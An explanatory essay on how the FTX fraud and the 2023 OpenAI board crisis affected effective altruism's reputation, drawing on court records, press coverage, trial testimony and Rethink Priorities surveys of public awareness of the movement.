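On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Alameda and FTX were supposed to be separate companies, and the report suggested that one was propping up the other. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that his company would sell its FTT. FTT's price fell and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not meet the withdrawals because Bankman-Fried had been using customer deposits to cover Alameda's trading and his own spending. On 8 November FTX stopped most withdrawals. Binance agreed in outline to buy the company but backed out a day later.

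FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and Bankman-Fried resigned. John J. Ray III, who took over, wrote in a court filing that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

The Future Fund's staff left the same week. In their notice, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised, and questioned whether the business that paid for the grants had been legitimate. Some recipients would never get money they had planned around, while others had already spent money that might have come from stolen deposits. Prosecutors later said that customers' funds had gone partly towards charitable contributions.

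In November 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts. The counts included fraud against FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders, according to AllSides' *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence* (2024). In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand, and put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

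Bankman-Fried has so far failed to overturn his conviction. In April 2026 Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had written himself (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, writing that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He has applied for a presidential pardon, and in September he asked the Supreme Court for a new trial (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026).

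His main argument is that FTX always owned more than it owed and merely ran short of cash. The most striking evidence is the Anthropic shares. In March 2024 the bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets to repay its creditors, agreed to sell two-thirds of the shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi investment company, and another was Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The estate later sold the rest for $452 million, as Patrick reported in *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The sales raised about $1.34 billion in total, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and helped to repay customers.

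The FTX bankruptcy estate would have made far more by waiting to sell its Anthropic stake. A forum post from June 2026, adam_rida's *FTX's former Anthropic stake would be worth about $75B at today's valuation*, multiplies the 7.84% stake that FTX once held by Anthropic's reported value of $965 billion. The result is too high because later funding rounds would have diluted the stake, but even a fraction of it would exceed FTX customers' total losses.

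None of this helps Bankman-Fried legally. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that lying to obtain someone's money is fraud, whether or not the liar means them to lose it. The appeals court called the later value of his purchases "irrelevant". The same reasoning applies outside court. The success of the Anthropic investment shows that Bankman-Fried, or someone advising him, was right about AI companies, but not that he was entitled to gamble with his customers' deposits.

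### What EA leaders had been told

The most damaging reporting for EA came four months after the bankruptcy, when TIME described a 2018 revolt at Alameda. TIME's sources said colleagues had found that Bankman-Fried took dangerous shortcuts and hid them. Bouscal said the firm didn't know how much money it had, kept no clear record of its trades, and didn't separate its own capital from the money it traded with.

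In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting figures, and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and all four left instead, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

Four people told TIME that, before and after the confrontation, Mac Aulay and others took these concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. The complaints were that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, refused to adopt standard business practices, took full ownership of the firm after promising to share it, and had sexual relationships with subordinates.

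The leaders seem to have done little about these concerns. By the end of 2018, senior figures were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board. One of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bouscal, who waited beside Mac Aulay during one of her calls with MacAskill, recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and CEA did not explain why. Beckstead went on to run the Future Fund.

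In his first public response, in November 2022, MacAskill said he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, "he betrayed me". He also wrote of his rage and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He declined to answer detailed questions from TIME, saying he didn't want to pre-empt an independent investigation then under way. Beckstead gave the same reason, and Karnofsky did not reply.

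The warnings were reason enough not to vouch for Bankman-Fried to Musk, and to check his accounts before he financed much of the movement, but they were not enough to predict that he would steal $8 billion. Nobody who gave them claims to have reported a specific crime or foreseen fraud on this scale. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after the revolt, so there was no FTX fraud to discover in 2018. Most of the sources are anonymous, and Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, whom some EA leaders already distrusted over her time at CEA. But TIME also reviewed the planning document and the emails, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

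### Whether EA's ideas contributed

Torres blames the philosophy, arguing that earning to give taught Bankman-Fried that a person may take part in something immoral if the proceeds go to a good enough cause. Torres cites MacAskill's academic work on the ethics of careers, which discusses working for "immoral organizations" to donate more. Torres argues that once results matter more than integrity, there is no clear limit on what a person may do.

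Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk gives this reading better support. Someone who spends money on himself gets much less out of his second billion than his first. Someone who intends to give it all away may expect the second billion to save nearly as many lives as the first, so gambles that a prudent banker would refuse begin to look like duties. In a March 2022 interview the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have, and asked if he would keep playing, double or nothing. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would. Each round multiplies the expected amount of world by

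2 × 0.51 = 1.02,

so a person who cares only about the expected total should never stop. After ten rounds that total has grown by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Replace the Earth with customers' deposits and this is a fair description of how FTX ended.

Ellison, who had also been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, told the jury at the trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that framework.

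EA's defenders usually argue that Bankman-Fried reasoned badly even by utilitarian standards, because a competent calculation would have counted the victims, the likelihood of getting caught and the harm to every cause he supported. MacAskill had written in *What We Owe the Future* that history is full of people who did wrong while believing they were doing good, and after the collapse he said that Bankman-Fried had not lived by EA's morals. Critics can answer that people tempted to steal are poor judges of their own calculations, which is why most moral traditions forbid theft outright. The two sides disagree about whether EA's warnings against lying and stealing were central to its teaching or advice that a confident young man could treat as optional.

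According to the rival reading, Bankman-Fried was an ordinary fraudster who found a movement that made him look good. He also deceived professional investors and won endorsements from celebrities such as the American football player Tom Brady. Much of his spending had nothing to do with altruism. The appeals court mentioned real estate and political contributions, and Torres lists private jets, a $35 million penthouse and $300 million of property in the Bahamas. Torres cites this as proof of EA's hypocrisy, since its leaders had repeated the story that he lived modestly. But the luxury also weakens the claim that he stole because he was a sincere utilitarian. In private messages in November 2022, which Vox published, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he agreed that a lot of it was.

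The revolt at Alameda also fits this reading. The colleagues who quit in 2018 were nearly all effective altruists who shared Sam Bankman-Fried's ideas about expected value and earning to give, but they concluded that he was dishonest. Those ideas therefore do little to explain his fraud, since a dozen or more people who held them objected to his conduct.

His motives may never be clear, and neither the interview nor the messages are reliable evidence of them. But the case against EA as an institution doesn't depend on his motives. EA donors supplied his capital, EA members were his first staff, and EA's best-known philosopher recommended him to others after being warned. In December 2022 the New Yorker essay *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* fairly concluded that EA's leaders had no way of knowing that FTX would collapse, but had "every incentive to ignore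 warnings". A person who had worked with MacAskill was harsher, calling it "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist".

Beliefs about AI played no visible part in the fraud, whichever reading is right, but they may have made people more willing to take the money. A longtermist who thinks a donation could help avert human extinction will find it very hard to refuse, and AI safety was one of the causes that made Bankman-Fried's billions look so valuable. This is a criticism of how the field's funders chose a donor, and it has no bearing on whether their concerns about AI are correct.

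### The first press coverage

Journalists immediately connected Bankman-Fried to effective altruism. Axios published an article on his failed altruism on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Scribner, who in 2026 called him EA's former "standard bearer", linked to that article. A week later, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* broke the news of the argument over his place at CEA. The New Yorker essay examined what part ideas had played in the affair and reported that some effective altruists feared the philosophy they shared with him might have led to his deceit.

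Coverage of the collapse mentioned AI safety only as a recipient of the money. At the beginning of December, within three weeks of the bankruptcy, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million in grants and investments into over 70 AI-related companies, laboratories and individual researchers. Nearly all of that sum was the Anthropic stake. Metz explained that many in Bankman-Fried's circle feared AI might eventually destroy the world. ChatGPT had been out for only a day or two, and few readers had reason to care about Anthropic, then a little-known start-up.

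TIME's March 2023 investigation shows how separate the FTX scandal and AI safety still were in press coverage. It discusses at length MacAskill's friendship with Bankman-Fried, the Future Fund's grants and the duty to protect humanity's future, but never mentions AI, so readers who relied on it would have thought less of EA without learning anything about AI safety.

The press made the connection more forcefully a year after the bankruptcy, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described the dispute as EA's second major crisis in a year, after Bankman-Fried's downfall, and called the entire field of AI safety "interwoven with effective altruism". It also found a common fault in the two episodes, saying that Bankman-Fried had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and ignored widely accepted norms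 for judging risky investments, and that OpenAI's directors had apparently acted without consulting lawyers or communications staff.

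## The OpenAI board crisis and the dispute over its cause

The directors who dismissed Altman did not answer to shareholders. OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Musk, set it up in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's article *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, the founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary start-up. They saw no realistic way to get government funding, and they didn't want one profit-making company to control superintelligent AI.

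They soon had to compromise, because training large models cost far more than they had raised. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft's investment eventually reached $13 billion. The non-profit's board kept control. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", as Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recalled. The board had a duty to humanity, not to investors or employees. Its independent directors owned no shares, and it could halt the company's work on AGI. But ChatGPT had made the company enormously valuable. By November 2023 employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*

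Before the crisis, OpenAI's backers had defended this arrangement or treated it as unimportant. Early that month, Microsoft's president argued that non-profit status made OpenAI more trustworthy than Meta. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of the subsidiary's first investors, dismissed questions about OpenAI's structure with "who freaking cares?" Semafor reported both remarks.

Several departures had left the board with six members. Altman, Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A majority of the six required four votes, and Sutskever voted with the three independent directors.

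### From the firing to Altman's return

On Friday 17 November the board announced Altman's departure as part of a "leadership transition" (OpenAI, 2023). The only reason it gave was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned in solidarity with Altman.

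The explanations that followed were hard to reconcile. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the board had acted "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took to mean the company was moving too fast. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff the decision had nothing to do with wrongdoing, finances, safety or security, and blamed a breakdown in communication. On Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" but didn't give the reason.

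By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research division, and OpenAI employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to join the two men there unless the directors resigned. Platformer reported that more than 95% of the staff had signed by mid-afternoon. Sutskever signed too, and wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." In the letter, the employees also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's managers that the company's destruction would be "consistent with" its mission.

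On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and by the next day the crisis was over. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The *Columbia Journalism Review* pointed out in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) that Altman did not get everything he might have wanted. He and Brockman lost their board seats, and the new directors promised an investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

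### How effective altruism got the blame

Commentators blamed effective altruism (EA) before Altman had his job back. On the Monday after he was fired, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the crisis with the collapse of FTX a year earlier and predicted that it would make EA "even less popular than it is already". Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" and would face lawsuits from investors. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) Armstrong didn't claim to know the cause, but he grouped EA and AI safety with hostility to progress, so anyone who accepted his guess had a reason to blame all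 three.

Khosla had been relaxed about OpenAI's structure a few days earlier, but he was now furious. In Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the opening of an article he wrote for the news site The Information, he blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. He wrote that its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also scoffed that job titles like Toner's, director of strategy at CSET, give people a false sense of understanding how start-ups work.

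In Semafor's article of 21 November, Tallinn, one of the movement's own donors, said the affair had exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He added that he was still confused about what had happened, but noted that people betting on a prediction market now expected it to have been bad for AI risk.

Writers who sympathised with the directors' worries about AI were also harsh about their competence. Platformer argued that the board had been right to care about the terms on which companies build AI, but that "AI safety folks have been made to look like laughingstocks". An article published by the business school IMD described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the firing and rehiring. Unlike most of the evidence about Roko's basilisk, these comments come from prominent people in the technology industry and the press, who gave their reasons at the time. But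 they are the views of a few outspoken people, not a measure of general opinion, and Khosla had an investment to protect.

### How many directors were effective altruists

Four of the six directors voted against Altman. Semafor wrote that three of them, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to effective altruism, and that the fourth, Sutskever, held views on AI generally sympathetic to it.

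The evidence that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism (EA) is strong. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and took over the board seat that Karnofsky gave up after Anthropic's founding. Her employer, CSET, began with a $55 million Open Philanthropy grant. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of EA's central charities, and earlier in 2023 MacAskill had named her as one of the movement's "senior figures". Both were also directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also had EA links. OpenAI had told a journalist in September that "none of our board members are effective altruists", which was misleading at best.

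The case for counting D'Angelo as an effective altruist is thin. Semafor pointed out that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar concerns about AI. Obsolete replied that none of the long-standing effective altruists its author asked thought D'Angelo was one. The EA Forum had mentioned Toner 87 times, McCauley 24 times and D'Angelo never. As for Sutskever, Obsolete objected that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines, and nobody would call them sympathetic to EA for that reason. Obsolete also criticised Semafor for bringing up Bankman-Fried without telling readers that he had once been its biggest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million Semafor raised before its launch.

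A stricter count therefore gives two effective altruists out of six board members. The board could not have dismissed Altman without their votes, but they also needed the votes of the head of a large technology company and OpenAI's own chief scientist to form a majority. This also weakens Semafor's complaint that EA's "strange detachment from practical expertise" explained the bungled firing, because half of the people who bungled it had co-founded companies worth billions.

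The FTX collapse had already made OpenAI's ties to EA an embarrassment inside the company. Shortly before the firing, some executives reportedly discussed on Slack whether OpenAI needed to cut its ties to the movement.

### Whether fear of AI caused the firing

In November 2023, critics accused the directors of wrecking a successful company because they were afraid of what it was building. This was a more specific charge than being effective altruists, since effective altruists could also have fired Altman for reasons any board would recognise.

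Journalists had some grounds for suspecting this. Understanding AI assumed that the four directors "believed they were protecting humanity", and cited reports that they disliked how fast Altman was turning OpenAI's research into products. At a conference that month OpenAI had announced customised chatbots, a step towards AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and their release reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Reuters linked the firing to Q*, a research project that could supposedly do simple mathematics and that some saw as a step towards AGI. Other sources soon disputed that Q* was a major advance or had anything to do with the firing.

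The first detailed findings came from the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee led by Taylor and Summers hired in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board's decision resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had given their reasons accurately in their original statement and had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

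This is the most explicit evidence against a safety motive, but it is hard to check because OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). The company had good reason to welcome a finding that cleared its products and let it keep its chief executive. The former directors had the opposite interest, so it matters that they also made honesty their main concern. After the review ended, Toner and McCauley said in a statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION*, 2024).

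Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Fortune (2024) reported that she also described a quarrel over an academic paper she had co-written in October 2023, which was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him.

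Taylor and Summers rejected her account. They replied that ChatGPT had used a model already available for more than eight months, and that in half a year of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". But that contact came after the crisis, when he had strong reason to be careful, so it does not answer the complaint that he had withheld information from the earlier board.

Further evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose for profit. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should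 dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from him because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions about his own future "disappear".

Sutskever also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam". His dissatisfaction therefore dates back to about November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The customised chatbots and Q* may have added to it, but they came too late to have started it. His view of Toner's paper doesn't fit the idea of an effective altruist plot either. He found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he had supported removing her.

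Two books published in 2025 emphasise different causes of Altman's ouster. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* traces it to Sutskever and Murati rather than the independent directors, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Murati had complained at length about Altman's "toxic" management style. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gives AI risk a larger role. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article adapted from Hao's book, in which Altman appears to have been trying to bypass safety procedures to save time. Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

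Witnesses in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, in May 2026, mostly described a problem of trust:

- Toner said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported.
- McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She added that oversight was weakening just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).
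- Murati said Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". But she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).
- Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", the creation of safe AGI included, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

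Altman disputed this description of him and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict does not settle the dispute because the case concerned the company's charitable purpose, not the reasons for the firing. The witnesses were not neutral either. Toner and McCauley were defending their own widely criticised decision, and Sutskever and Murati had both founded rival AI companies. But Sutskever's testimony against Altman is more credible because he still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage its chief executive.

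The evidence strongly suggests that the board fired Altman because it distrusted him. Witnesses with conflicting interests agree on this, and it matches the only reason the board gave at the time. No director has said that the board acted to stop a dangerous model or to slow research down. But concern about AI helps to explain why the distrust seemed so serious. A board whose task is to keep AGI safe depends on what its chief executive tells it, and some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety. One section of Sutskever's memo, which he filed under "lying", dealt with whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the company's internal safety board. WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account are compatible if the directors worried less about any particular product than about whether Altman would tell them the truth about the company's products.

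The directors' beliefs about AI are much easier to see in what they did after the firing. Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would betray its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that a collapse would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but thought the answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. The others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. An ordinary board would have been very unlikely to consider handing the company to a competitor. Critics who saw ideology in the board's actions had a point about that weekend, though they were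 probably wrong about the cause of the firing.

Later evidence has supported the charge that the board was incompetent more than the charge that it was fanatical. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without warning the important parties, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not checked her stories with the other people involved because, he said, "it didn't occur to me".

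### Why the first explanation lasted

The board stayed silent about its decision for four days, which left others to explain it. Hagey reports that the directors felt they could not reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, and had counted on her to calm the staff. She joined the revolt instead. Sutskever had feared that his memo would leak and had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's departure.

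Lightcap and Shear then ruled out several serious reasons for the firing without offering a new one. Platformer observed that this "all but" exonerated Altman and that the board's silence made him the hero of the story. Journalists had little to go on except Sutskever's remark about AGI and the directors' careers, and two of the directors had career ties to effective altruism. Shear had denied a safety dispute on the Sunday, before Roberts and Semafor published, but his denial was less persuasive than an explanation that included names, grants and a recent scandal. Toner did not speak openly about the firing until May 2024, six months later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

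Her disclosures changed how some journalists wrote about Altman. Fortune (2024) wrote that the lack of clear reasons for his firing had once made him look wronged by "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", but that "now we know a lot more". A year later Fortune (2025) called him "a polarizing figure within the industry". By the time of the trial, his honesty was a leading theme of the coverage. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony against him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that the first question of his cross-examination was "Are you completely trustworthy?" and that he answered, "I believe so."

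The directors gained less, because although sworn testimony now supported their complaints, Altman's loss of credibility did not make their handling of the firing look any better. The effective altruism label faded from some coverage, and Ortutay and O'Brien, Reuters and The Mendocino Voice all reported the testimony about the ouster without mentioning it. But one of OpenAI's lawyers raised the connection at Sutskever's deposition, asking him about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy and about Karnofsky's ties to that organisation and marriage to an Anthropic co-founder. A handful of articles is too few to show how coverage changed overall, and there is no sign that Armstrong or Khosla changed their minds.

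### The case against self-governance

Some observers thought the crisis instead discredited the idea that an AI company can restrain itself, because OpenAI's safeguard had failed the first time anybody tried to use it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article, argued that a group of very rich people had stripped a non-profit of its power because they disliked its choice of chief executive. The board had the formal power to fire anyone, but Microsoft could hire the entire staff, and the employees stood to lose a lucrative share sale.

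Toner and McCauley (2024) made this argument in *The Economist*, in *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*. Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision to remove Altman and called for governments to regulate AI companies. McCauley later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board in 2018, believing that it could withstand pressure from investors. Tallinn had drawn much the same conclusion as Toner and McCauley during the crisis, when he told Semafor that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended". His remark is a criticism of EA's plans for AI companies, but it is also an argument for the outside regulation that many AI safety advocates want.

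Later events at OpenAI partly supported this reading. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on keeping advanced AI under human control, wrote in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified at the trial that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, and that the company had broken up two of its safety teams by the end of 2024. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom CJR quoted, had predicted in November 2023 that an attempt to slow AI down would speed it up.

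The crisis counts against self-governance in general only if a more capable board would also have lost. Platformer argued that this board could never have beaten Altman, even if it had explained itself well, because he was too popular and the staff had come to see the non-profit as an afterthought. The directors' mistakes make that hard to judge. They withheld their evidence from the employees whose support they needed, and within three days the colleague who had written the case against Altman signed a letter calling for his return.

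## Surveys of the public, students and members

The investors and journalists who blamed effective altruism for the OpenAI crisis followed the technology industry for a living, but most other Americans did not know what effective altruism was. The fullest evidence comes from Pulse, a series of surveys of US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to EA. Rethink Priorities questioned 4,890 people between July and September 2024 and about 5,600 more between February and April 2025. It weighted the second group's answers to match the adult population in age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

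### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Asking people whether they have heard of a term gives inflated figures, because many recognise the separate words and assume they know the whole term. To see how often this happens, Rethink Priorities included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", in its survey. More respondents said they had heard of it (8%) than of the real term "longtermism" (5%).

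Rethink Priorities therefore used three thresholds of awareness:

- Claimed: the respondent picks effective altruism from the list.
- Permissive: the respondent also claims at least a basic understanding of the term and writes an explanation that alludes to some of EA's core ideas.
- Stringent: the explanation refers unmistakably to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. Copied definitions don't count.

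In both waves, 12% of adults claimed to know the term, but only 1 to 2% met the permissive threshold and fewer than 1% met the stringent one. Claims to know its leading figures were no more reliable. In 2024, about as many people said they recognised MacAskill and Bostrom as said they recognised a person the pollsters had made up, "Jim Spacer".

These checks matter because the polling company YouGov had already published a higher figure, reporting in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' reply, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, points out that 19% had already claimed to know the term in April 2022, before FTX failed and drew the publicity that might seem to explain YouGov's figure. The 19% came from the organisation's own survey of 6,130 adults, described in *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* Only 2.6% passed that survey's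 strictest checks, and the researchers suspected that even this was too high. The reply also reports that in October 2023, 16% claimed to know the term, 3% seemed really to know it and about 1% passed a stricter test.

| Date of survey | Said they had heard of EA | Passed the strictest check |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | under 1% |
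| February–April 2025 | 12% | under 1% |

There is no sign that the FTX collapse made effective altruism more widely known. Awareness figures drift downwards, although Rethink Priorities calls the 2023 results roughly in line with the earlier ones and warns that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term.

The FTX fraud was much better known than EA. In 2025, 16% of adults said they had heard of FTX and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried, down from 19% and 22% the year before. No more than 2% could describe EA, so at least seven in eight of those who had heard of FTX could not, and they presumably saw the fraud as a story about cryptocurrency.

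### What the few who know it think

Opinion among the small group who did know EA was mostly favourable. In 2025, depending on the threshold, 65 to 70% were at least slightly positive and 20 to 28% were negative. Combining those shares with the 1 to 2% who were aware gives the proportion of all adults who knew what effective altruism was and disliked it:

lowest estimate: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%

highest estimate: 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.56%

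That is between one adult in 500 and one in 180. The FTX collapse cannot have created all of these critics, because EA already had some. But the calculation leaves out admirers who became less enthusiastic without becoming critics, and people who have a vague bad impression of EA but couldn't describe it.

In 2024, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, and all nine felt negative about the movement. *Pulse 2024* reports that they made up more than half of all respondents with a negative view, so at most 17 of the 4,890 people sampled had one.

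Those nine people also explain a result that looks worse for EA than it is. In 2024, 38% of respondents who met the stringent threshold felt negative, compared with 22% of everyone who met the permissive one. A reader on the EA Forum took this to mean that people like EA less the more they know about it. The researchers replied that the thresholds measured how sure they were that a person had come across EA, and that a mention of FTX was enough to meet the stringent one, however little else the person knew. Only 39 people met it. If 38% of them were negative, that is about 15 people. Without the nine who brought up FTX, six critics would remain among 30 people, or 20%, which is close to the share in the larger group. (This ignores the survey's weighting, so it is approximate.)

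It is hard to say how much those nine people's opinions fell. *Pulse 2024* suggests that some people may have come across EA only through the scandal. If so, FTX gave them a bad first impression of EA rather than lowering an opinion they already held. Both harm the movement, but the harm is smaller when the person would otherwise never have heard of it.

In 2025 Rethink Priorities compared people who knew of both EA and FTX with people who knew only of EA. At the stringent threshold, the first group rated EA 4.4 on average and the second rated it 5.6. At the permissive threshold, the ratings were 4.5 and 5.5. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008 and p = 0.01). *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a mid-2023 summary of survey results, reports a larger gap of 1.5 standard deviations, with a wide margin of uncertainty. If ratings followed a bell curve,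 a typical person who knew of both would have rated EA lower than about 93% of those who had not heard of FTX did.

These comparisons are good evidence that FTX hurt EA's reputation among people who had heard of both, but the correlation has other possible explanations. People who know of FTX probably read more business and technology news, where they would also see other criticisms of EA. People who already disliked EA would also have had more reason to remember FTX.

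Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about EA both before and after the collapse, which avoids some of these problems, and found that opinion of it had not fallen. Most of those who knew of EA still felt positive about it, perhaps slightly more so than before, and about 99% of them did not mention FTX. This is compatible with the gap in ratings, because if very few people know about both the movement and the fraud, their opinions can drop sharply without moving the average.

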